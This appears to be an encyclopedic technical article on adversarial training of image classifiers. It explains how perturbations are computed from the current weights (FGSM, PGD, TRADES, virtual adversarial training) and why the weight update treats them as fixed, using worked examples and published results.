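# Adversarial training against a classifier's own current weights

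## What adversarial training is and where it came from

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, the program looks for small changes to the inputs that would make the classifier answer wrongly, then trains it to give the right answer on the changed inputs. The program computes those changes from the classifier's current weights. Each update to the weights can alter which changes do the most harm, so the program computes new ones at every step. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, mostly between 2013 and 2017.

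### One loss, two gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. In a neural network, these probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. Training also uses a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is near zero when the classifier puts almost all its probability on the correct label, and it grows as that probability shrinks.

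A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each of a set of numbers went up slightly. Ordinary training holds the images fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. But the loss also depends on the pixels, so the same method can compute a gradient with respect to them. An attacker holds the weights fixed and moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 forum essay, points out that the property that makes it possible to train these networks also makes it possible to break them. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), likewise describes the attack as an optimisation much like training, but over the input instead of the weights.

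Suppose a classifier takes only two pixels as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "bird" when the score is positive. Its weights are 1 and −0.5. A picture of a bird with pixel values 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.35, so the classifier labels it correctly. For pictures of birds, let the loss be minus the score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is then minus the weights, so an attacker raises the loss by lowering the first pixel and raising the second. Moving each by 0.3 gives pixel values of 0.3 and 0.8, the score falls to −0.1, and the classifier misclassifies the picture.

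The gradient with respect to the weights is minus the pixels, so a training step on the altered picture adds a multiple of its pixel values to the weights. With a step size of 1, the weights become 1.3 and 0.3, and the altered picture now scores 0.63. Because the second weight has changed sign, brightening the second pixel now raises the score. The most harmful change of the same size now darkens both pixels and lowers the score to 0.45. Real networks have far more weights and usually take far smaller steps, but the attack is computed from the current weights because an update can make the old attack less harmful than a new one.

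### Adversarial examples and those who make them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change, chosen by optimisation, that makes a network misclassify it. The change is called the perturbation, written δ. The term has since come to be used more loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applies "adversarial" to the output of any procedure that aims at a worst-case change, even if the classifier still labels the result correctly. The looser sense suits training because the weight update uses every perturbed input, including those on which the attack failed.

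The perturbation must be limited, or the attacker could replace the bird with a photograph of a bicycle. This limit is called the budget, ε. Most work on images lets the attacker change each pixel by at most ε. Other work caps the straight-line distance between the old and new images, or allows small rotations and shifts. The budget must be small enough that the original label stays correct. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) criticise an earlier evaluation for using too large a budget. It reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, but any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

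Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system. The attacker who matters for this method has the weights and can therefore compute the gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Such an attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means computing adversarial examples on a different model, often one they built themselves, and then using them on the target.

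Transfer works because models trained separately tend to share some of their weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool the first network on every test image produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still produced an error rate under 3%.

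Real attackers often don't need gradients. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers reviewed 4,600 samples the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images. The white-box attacker is a deliberately pessimistic assumption, useful for testing a system against the worst case. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a second reason to care about the worst case, related to AI alignment. A learned function that judges whether an action looks good may be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe when a powerful search looks for whatever scores highest.

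### The training loop

The procedure fits in a short list.

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the current weights fixed and compute for each input a perturbation, within the budget, that raises the loss.
3. Update those same weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.
4. Discard the perturbations, take the next batch, and go back to step 2 until training ends.

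The classifier trains on the perturbed input, with the original label as the target. Given a perturbed photograph of a bird, for example, it learns to answer "bird" rather than to flag the input as perturbed or reconstruct the perturbation.

The program has only just generated the perturbed photograph, so no person has checked its label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares adversarial training to active learning, in which a model selects new points for a person to label. In adversarial training, a crude rule replaces the person and copies the label of the nearby original. The smaller the allowed perturbation, the more reliable the copied label is.

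Training passes through the dataset many times. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so with batches of 100, each image comes up again after 600 weight updates. The training loop then computes a new attack on that image using the updated weights.

Some implementations perturb every input in the batch and others leave some clean, but all of them compute the perturbations from the current weights, which the next update then changes.

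### What it is easily mistaken for

Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than adversarial training, but it is a poor substitute because random noise in high dimensions almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose. For example, a simple model might multiply each of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit by a weight of either 0.1 or -0.1 and add up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction changes the total by 7.84. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.28.

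Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise, using MNIST. Networks trained on noise misclassified between 86% and 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network with neither kind of training, while an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. The test used the same simple attack as the training, so it is weak evidence about stronger attacks, but the advantage over noise is clear. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues contrast adversarial training with data augmentation, the common practice of training on shifted or flipped copies of images. Augmentation averages the loss over random changes, whereas adversarial training uses the loss from the worst change it can find.

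The method also differs from enlarging the dataset once. One could attack a finished classifier, add the resulting examples to the dataset with their correct labels, and train again. Those examples would be hard for the old weights but would not necessarily stay hard for the new ones, as the two-pixel case shows. Kurakin and colleagues describe the basic idea as injecting adversarial examples into the training set, which sounds like a one-time addition, but the rest of their sentence makes clear that they generate new examples at every training step.

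Because of its name, adversarial training can also be confused with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which appeared in the same period. Ian Goodfellow, the first author, Jean Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They train two networks against each other, each with its own weights. A generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image came from the generator or from the real data. The goal is usually a good generator. In one paragraph of the paper, Goodfellow and colleagues caution readers not to confuse GANs with adversarial examples. The adversarial training described here uses only one network. The attacker is a calculation on that network's gradients, with no weights of its own and nothing to carry over from one batch to the next.

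### How the idea developed

Work on fooling classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and to two groups that showed in 2004 how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, and independently Szegedy and colleagues, used gradients to construct inputs that fool classifiers.

Szegedy and colleagues also made the first attempt in this line of work to train on adversarial examples. They compared the idea to hard-negative mining, a practice in computer vision of finding the training examples that a model gets wrong and giving them more emphasis in the next round. For each image, they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they had to repeat the search with different settings to find it. This took too much computation to do for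 every image at every step, so they kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the ordinary training data, and continuously replaced a random part of it. Some of the pool was therefore always left over from earlier weights.

They reported an error rate under 1.2% on unperturbed digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. Oddly, they saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the signals passing between the network's layers, with a separate pool for each layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help more than perturbing the image. This method differed considerably from the present one, because it had a different purpose and its attacks were less closely matched to the network's current weights.

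A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around a given input, so a single gradient is enough to find a damaging perturbation. This made the attack fast enough to compute new perturbations at every training step. Their training loss gave equal weight to the clean input and its perturbed copy, and they described the effect as continually renewing the supply of adversarial examples to resist "the current version of the model". This is the first clear statement in this line of work of training against a model's current weights. They still presented it largely as a way to reduce ordinary test error, with resistance to attack as a further benefit.

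Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, training on 50 machines at once. Their Algorithm 1 generates adversarial examples "using current state of the network" and then takes one training step on a batch that mixes them with clean images. They perturbed 16 of every 32 images. The trained networks withstood attacks that use one gradient but remained almost as vulnerable as before to attacks that take many small steps, and training on many-step attacks did not help.

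Mądry and colleagues defined what the training should achieve before choosing a method. They first specified which perturbations the attacker may use, then looked for weights that make the average loss as low as possible when the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input. This makes the attack and the training two parts of one problem, and any particular attack is an approximate solution to the inner part, finding the worst perturbation. They also trained with a stronger attack that takes many small steps and, unlike Kurakin and colleagues, obtained resistance to attacks of that kind on small images.

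Mądry and colleagues (2017) trace the worst-case formulation to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on such problems began in 1939, and credit two groups with applying versions of it to adversarial training in 2015. One of those groups, Huang, Xu and colleagues, derived a training algorithm from a formal min-max problem in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) and replaced the entire batch with perturbed inputs. According to Mądry and colleagues, both groups considered only one-step attackers and held that the attacker's half of the problem could be hard to solve. Experiments in the 2017 paper suggested that many-step attacks solve it well enough in practice.

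NIST reports that stronger attacks have defeated many proposed defences, and lists adversarial training as one of three kinds that have proved resilient. The other two are randomized smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer under random noise, and formal verification. NIST also says that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes extra computation, because it generates new attacks throughout training.

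## How the perturbed examples are computed and labelled

Step 2 of the training loop uses a perturbation that raises the loss without exceeding the budget. Finding the worst such perturbation exactly would take too long for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The one that requires the least computation treats the loss as a linear function of the input.

### One gradient

Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss and g for its gradient with respect to the pixels, taken at the clean input. If the perturbation δ is small, then

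L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where n is the number of pixels. The first term on the right does not depend on δ. Each of the others involves a single pixel, so the attacker can choose every pixel's change separately. When δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, the product gᵢδᵢ is largest if the pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ. For the whole image, that means

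δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses only the sign of each gradient, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the most sensitive one. This is because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and moving one pixel less would not let the attacker move another more.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the same linear problem for a family of limits that includes the per-pixel limit. If the limit is on the straight-line distance between the old and new images, the solution is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient, and more sensitive pixels change more. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the solution changes only the most sensitive pixel.

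Lyu and colleagues also substitute these solutions into the training loss. To a first approximation, training on FGSM examples adds ε times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients to the ordinary loss, which penalises a classifier whose loss is steep around the training inputs.

### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

The straight-line argument is exact for logistic regression. This classifier computes a score w·x + b, the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias, and chooses between two labels, +1 and −1, by the sign of the score. If y is the correct label, the margin is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), which falls as the margin grows.

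An attacker who wants the highest loss therefore wants the lowest margin. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the best choice under a per-pixel limit is δ = −yε · sign(w). This lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM gives the same perturbation, so here it finds the true worst case. Adversarial training of logistic regression then means minimising the average of

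log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues derive this result, but their printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for the label +1. They tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

As an example, one training step starts with weights w = (1, −0.4), no bias, an input x = (1, 0.5) with the label +1, a budget of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1. The budget is much too large for real images, but it makes the changes easy to see. The margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. The absolute weights add up to 1.4, so the attack can lower the margin by 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. It does this by moving the input to (0.5, 1), where the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644.

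The update again adds a multiple of the perturbed input to the weights. For this loss the multiple is 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin. At a margin of 0.1 the multiple is 0.475, so the new weights are about (1.24, 0.075).

| Input | Loss at the old weights | Loss at the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0.5) | 0.371 | 0.246 |
| Old worst case, (0.5, 1) | 0.644 | 0.405 |
| New worst case, (0.5, 0) | 0.474 | 0.431 |

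As in the two-pixel bird example, the second weight has changed sign and the old perturbation is no longer the worst one. It gives a loss of 0.405, while lowering both inputs gives 0.431, which is now the worst-case loss (the highest loss any perturbation within the budget can cause). This is still lower than the worst-case loss of 0.509 that an ordinary training step on the clean input, with the same learning rate, would have left.

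The term ε‖w‖₁ closely resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that keeps weights small by adding c‖w‖₁ to the training loss, for some constant c. Weight decay adds its term outside the logarithm in the loss, so it pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force c, however well the classifier is doing. In adversarial training the term is inside the logarithm, and its pull is ε/(1 + exp(m′)), where m′ is the margin after the attack. This pull is half of ε at m′ = 0 and less than one hundredth of ε at m′ = 5, so the penalty from an attacked input nearly disappears once the classifier labels it correctly and with confidence.

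For this reason Goodfellow and colleagues describe weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training. It is even more pessimistic when there are many labels, because it treats the attacker as able to choose a separate perturbation against each label's weights, when a single perturbation has to work against all of them. On MNIST they got good results from adversarial training with a budget of 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit. They also note that a model too simple to reach large margins always incurs the adversarial penalty, so adversarial training makes a poor fit worse.

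### Many small gradients

Deep networks aren't linear, so the gradient at the clean image may be a bad guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of images when used against ordinary ImageNet networks with budgets between 2 and 32 (on pixels that run from 0 to 255), so a much larger budget barely raised the error rate. An attack that took many small steps towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability succeeded on more than 99% of images.

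Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard multi-step attack, repeats a small version of FGSM, computing a fresh gradient at the current point each time. After each step, it projects the perturbation back into the budget by replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation. Under a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel's change. Kurakin and colleagues had already used such an attack starting from the clean image, whereas Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget.

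For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 out of 255 and seven steps of size 2. Suppose the random start changes one pixel by −3 and its gradient stays positive. The change then goes from −3 to −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sixth step would take it to 9, so the attack clips it to 8, where it stays. A change that starts at −8 reaches only 6 after all seven steps. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01.

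The pseudocode below shows one full training step with a per-pixel budget and pixel values between 0 and 1. K is the number of attack steps, s is the size of each attack step, and η is the learning rate.

```
input: current weights θ, a batch of images x, their labels y

δ ← random numbers between −ε and ε, one for each pixel
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the pixels
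    δ ← δ + s · sign(g)
    δ ← clip δ to the range −ε to ε
    δ ← clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1, then subtract x

x_adv ← x + δ, from here on treated as ordinary data
h ← gradient of the average of L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to θ
θ ← θ − η · h
```

With K = 1, s = ε and a starting point of δ = 0, the attack is FGSM. The weights θ do not change inside the loop, so all K gradients come from the same network.

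Every gradient takes one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch. Adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K + 1, which is two for FGSM, eight for the seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 and 41 for the 40-step attack on MNIST. The count for FGSM is consistent with the estimate by Lyu and colleagues that a one-step attack roughly doubles training time. Each step of an attack starts where the last one stopped, so extra processors can divide up the images but must still run the steps for each image in order.

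Both the budget and the length of the attack can vary during training. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with one fixed budget resisted only that budget, so they drew a new one at random for each image, between 0 and 16. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested several such choices on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. Raising the budget gradually over the first 10 to 20 passes through the data made almost no difference. Stopping the attack on an image soon after the network misclassifies it, which makes the attack milder, raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 82.5% to about 86%. But it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of four test attacks, from 48.5% to about 46%.

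### How close PGD comes to the worst case

If the training attack often stopped at a poor perturbation, the training examples would misrepresent the network's weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues therefore checked how much the attack's result depends on its random start. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets and continued each run until the loss levelled off.

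For any given image and network, runs from different random starts ended with similar losses and no outliers. The perturbations they found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. A great many different perturbations seem to do about equal harm, and a single run finds one of them. Mądry and colleagues therefore use one run per image in each pass through the training data, with a new random start each time.

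This is good evidence that PGD restarts reach similar losses, but weaker evidence that they find the worst case, because all 100,000 runs could miss a narrow peak in the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, and conjecture only that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the network. On their own MNIST network, accuracy under the 40-step attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with the best of 20, so for almost 3% of images, one run failed to fool the network and another succeeded.

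The number of steps can matter far more than the number of starts. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained an ImageNet network against ten-step PGD, using a method that includes clean images in the loss. It classified 38.1% of images correctly under a ten-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. With 30 steps in training and a somewhat larger network, accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 23.0%. So on a hard dataset with a large perturbation budget (theirs was 16 out of 255), ten steps can find a loss far below what more steps would find.

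### Which version of the network to attack

The current weights do not fully determine which function the attack differentiates, because some parts of a network behave differently in training and evaluation modes. The main one is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard mean and spread. It takes the mean and variance from the current batch in training mode, but uses running averages saved from earlier batches in evaluation mode so that a user can classify one image at a time.

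If the attack runs with the network in training mode, the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch and on how the attack has changed them. In evaluation mode, the attacked network is closer to the one people will eventually use, but differs slightly from the one the next update will train. Published code includes both approaches, and Mądry and colleagues attack in training mode.

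Pang and colleagues compared the two modes on six network designs. Attacking in evaluation mode raised clean accuracy on all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose on three designs and fell on three, never by more than 0.4 points. Clean accuracy also rose with other forms of adversarial training, though one gain was under 0.1 points. They recommend evaluation mode because, in training mode, every intermediate step of a PGD attack feeds into the running averages, which then reflect a mixture of examples from unfinished attacks. The gain in clean accuracy looks real because it appears so consistently. The differences in robustness are too small and too mixed to favour either mode.

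Xie and Yuille found that in an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the variances within single batches had still not settled to the running averages by the end of training. They switched to the running averages for the last 10 of 110 passes through the data, and accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose by 3.0 points. The switch also changed the network during the weight updates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on the attack.

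Dropout also changes with the mode. It switches off a random selection of signals during training and none in use. An attack computed in training mode therefore targets a randomly thinned network, which may differ from the one used for the update that follows. When Kurakin and colleagues trained without dropout, without label smoothing (described below) or without both, accuracy on adversarial examples rose by 1 to 1.5 points and clean accuracy fell by up to half a point. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in one small network, randomly dropping parts of the input kept the one-step attack from weakening during training, perhaps because it made the attacks more varied. That network also learned much more slowly, and three other designs gained little. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment compares attacks with dropout on and off while keeping the rest of training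 the same.

Whether to perturb data before or after preprocessing is a similar choice with larger consequences. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that helps align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Software rescales each stretch of sensor readings to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, pads it with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to the network. An attacker who changes the network's input directly can create values that no sensor readings could produce. Such an attack appeared to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 9.5%, but when Fink and colleagues checked the same perturbations against the full system and their model of realistic noise, accuracy was 76.7%. To avoid this problem, they perturbed the raw signal, computed gradients back through the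 rescaling and padding, and fine-tuned the network on fresh PGD examples made this way.

### When the copied label is wrong

In the pseudocode, the perturbed image keeps the label y of the original, which is safe only while the budget is small. Goodfellow and colleagues offer two arguments for particular budgets. Digital images usually store each pixel with 8 bits, so a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than one part in 255. Each pixel of an MNIST digit is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit after every pixel has changed by up to 0.25.

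Copying the original label no longer works once the budget is large enough to turn every image the same grey. The training data could then contain identical grey squares with every label. If there are ten equally common labels, a classifier does best on these squares by giving each label a probability of one tenth, for a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. No weights can bring the average worst-case loss below that.

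Copying a clean image's label to its perturbed version can produce contradictory labels. If two images have different labels and no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, the image halfway between them is within the budget of both, and its label depends on which one it was perturbed from. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can defeat it on every one, because an input with the other label is always within ε. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker, so it has the lower worst-case error. This happens because a perturbed input that crosses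 into the next interval belongs to the other class but keeps its original label.

A milder adjustment is label smoothing, which moves a small share of the target probability from the correct label to the others. Pang and colleagues found that a smoothing of 0.3 raised one network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 49.2%, and that 0.4 gave a smaller gain. They warn that label smoothing may also mask gradients, making them misleading to an attack while harmful perturbations still exist, so such small gains need careful testing.

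The attack also uses a label, which need not be the true one. The training attack that Kurakin and colleagues preferred took one step towards the label the network considered least likely, partly because a classifier can learn to read the true label from the pattern of an FGSM perturbation. The weight update still used the true label as its target. They also tried training with FGSM using the network's top prediction in place of the true label. After 90,000 updates, a network trained this way classified 40.0% of images correctly under ordinary FGSM with a budget of 16, only slightly more than the 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training. Training with the least likely label gave 72.2%. These tests used only one-step attacks.

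### Clean inputs in the training loss

The pseudocode trains on perturbed inputs alone, as Mądry and colleagues do. Earlier work kept clean inputs in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + δ, y)

with α = 0.5. The value was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other.

Kurakin and colleagues instead replaced part of each batch. With m images in the batch, k of them perturbed, their loss is

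[ sum of L over the m − k clean images + λ · sum of L over the k perturbed images ] / (m − k + λk)

Kurakin and colleagues set λ = 0.3. With m = 32 and k = 16, the perturbed half of the batch carries only 4.8 of a total weight of 20.8, or about 23%. When they increased the number of perturbed images from 4 to 16, accuracy under their one-step attack with a budget of 16 rose from 65.8% to 75.4%. Perturbing all 32 raised it only to 75.8%, and clean accuracy dropped from 77.6% to 76.3%. These results suggest that a mixture of clean and perturbed images is a better choice than a fully perturbed batch.

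Xie and Yuille reached the opposite result with a multi-step attack. They trained ImageNet networks against 30-step PGD and tested them against 2,000-step PGD. Training on the clean and perturbed versions of each image, weighted equally, gave 20.9% accuracy under attack, while training on the perturbed versions alone gave 39.2%. The mixture was also far more sensitive to the quality of the training attack. When training used five steps instead of 30, the network trained on perturbed images alone lost 3.3 points, and the one trained on the mixture lost all of its accuracy.

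Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation. Clean and perturbed images produce signals with different means and variances, and a single set of averages describes neither group well. When they gave each group its own normalisation, the mixture reached 38.3%, provided that the network used the averages for perturbed images at test time. Normalising each image separately instead gave 39.0% and a clean accuracy of 67.5%, up from 62.3% for training on perturbed images alone. Clean images as such therefore seem harmless. The damage came from batch normalisation, and it did not appear when they halved the budget to 8. Kurakin and colleagues were unlikely to see it because their comparison used only one-step attacks.

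### Targets from the model's own predictions

The target for a perturbed input can also be the classifier's own prediction for the original input, rather than the correct label. Training then requires the prediction to stay the same when the input changes slightly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced this idea in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, mainly for datasets in which most examples have no label.

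A measure of the difference between two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p and q are two lists of label probabilities, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = the sum over all labels k of pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they separate. Write f(θ, x) for the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for x, and θ̂ for a frozen copy of the current weights. Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the current prediction most,

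δ = the δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL( f(θ̂, x) ‖ f(θ, x + δ) )

and then updates the weights to lower

L(θ, x, y) + KL( f(θ̂, x) ‖ f(θ, x + δ) )

averaging the first term over the labelled examples and the second over all of them. The "virtual" label is the prediction f(θ̂, x), which stands in for a label nobody has supplied. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, argue that this is reasonable when there are enough labelled examples for the prediction to be nearly right. Early in training it may well be wrong, and the second term then asks the classifier to repeat its mistake consistently. Only the labelled examples pull it back.

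FGSM does not work here because the two predictions are identical at δ = 0, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. They take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient there and use its direction, scaled to length ε, as the perturbation. Repeating these steps would bring the perturbation closer to the direction of greatest curvature, but they find that very few repetitions are enough. The method takes no more than three times as much computation as ordinary training.

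Zhang and colleagues arrived at a similar loss by asking where errors under attack come from. A classifier fails on an attacked input for one of two reasons. Either it was already wrong on the clean input, or it was right but the input lay so close to the boundary between two labels that the attack could push it across. The error rate under attack is exactly the sum of these two rates. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

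L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(θ, x) ‖ f(θ, x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second pushes the boundary away from those inputs. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β. They also state the second term more generally, so that it can use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, instead of the divergence. The attack is the same with either one, because the two differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on δ.

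TRADES computes the attack by running PGD on the divergence. The divergence has the same zero gradient at the clean input, so PGD must start from a very small random change, with a standard deviation of 0.001. In ordinary PGD, a random start is helpful but not required.

The number β sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. In the extreme example with alternating labels, a β near zero leads to the classifier that follows the rule, and a very large β leads to the one that always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8 out of 255, Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They used values of 1 and 6 for their main experiments. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training attacks that need less compute, still uses TRADES with β = 6 and ten PGD steps as a baseline.

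Virtual adversarial training holds the clean prediction fixed during the weight update, so the update can lower the divergence only by moving the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. In TRADES, both predictions depend on the weights being updated, so the update can also move the clean prediction towards the perturbed one, for example by making the classifier less confident on clean images. Only the first term of the loss penalizes this.

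## Why the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed

The weight update treats the perturbed image as if it were part of the original dataset. But the perturbation depends on the weights, so an update that leaves out this dependence could in principle make the classifier easier to attack than before. Checking whether it does requires an exact statement of the training objective.

### The min-max objective

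Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise

ρ(θ) = the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The order of the two operations matters. The attacker picks δ after seeing θ, so the weights have to do well against every allowed perturbation of an image. If the attacker had to commit first to one perturbation per image, the classifier could simply learn those particular images.

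A low enough value of this objective guarantees robustness. For cross-entropy, the loss on an input is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. When the classifier gets an input wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss on an image is below that, no perturbation within the budget can fool the classifier, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

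For a single image, write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss and δ*(θ) for the perturbation that causes it. Then φ(θ) = L(θ, x + δ*(θ), y), and the weights appear in two places. The chain rule gives one term for each:

dφ/dθ = ∇θL + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δL

Here ∇θL is the gradient with respect to the weights and ∇δL is the gradient with respect to the perturbation, both taken at δ*. The first term is the ordinary update, with the perturbation held fixed. The second term multiplies dδ*/dθ, the rate at which the perturbation changes with the weights, by ∇δL. Researchers call dδ*/dθ the implicit gradient because δ* is defined only as the solution of an optimisation problem.

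Almost all adversarial training leaves out the second term, which saves a lot of computation. For a network with 11 million weights and a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the implicit gradient has more than 30 billion entries. A program can compute the product in the formula without storing all of them, but it must then differentiate through the attack. Two mathematical arguments, which prove different things, also support leaving the term out.

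### The sign function has no slope

FGSM moves every pixel by ε times the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps from −1 to 1. A tiny change in the weights therefore almost never changes any sign, so the perturbation stays the same and its derivative with respect to the weights is zero. The same holds for PGD from a given starting point, because each of its steps also uses only the signs of the gradient.

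In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that, for a one-step attack with a random start, including the implicit term leaves the weight update unchanged. This term accounts for how the perturbation changes with the weights. It is zero because the attack uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero wherever it is defined.

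A zero derivative is only limited reassurance, because the attack responds to the weights in jumps and the derivative doesn't show when the next jump will come. In the logistic regression example, a single update reversed the worst change to the second input, and the derivative did not indicate this beforehand. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that gradient descent on FGSM examples cannot account for how the attacker will react to the new weights.

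### Danskin's theorem

The other argument concerns the true worst case and does not depend on the sign function. It uses Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about differentiating a maximum. Suppose that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ, and that exactly one perturbation δ* within the budget attains the maximum. Then φ has a gradient at θ, and it is

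∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

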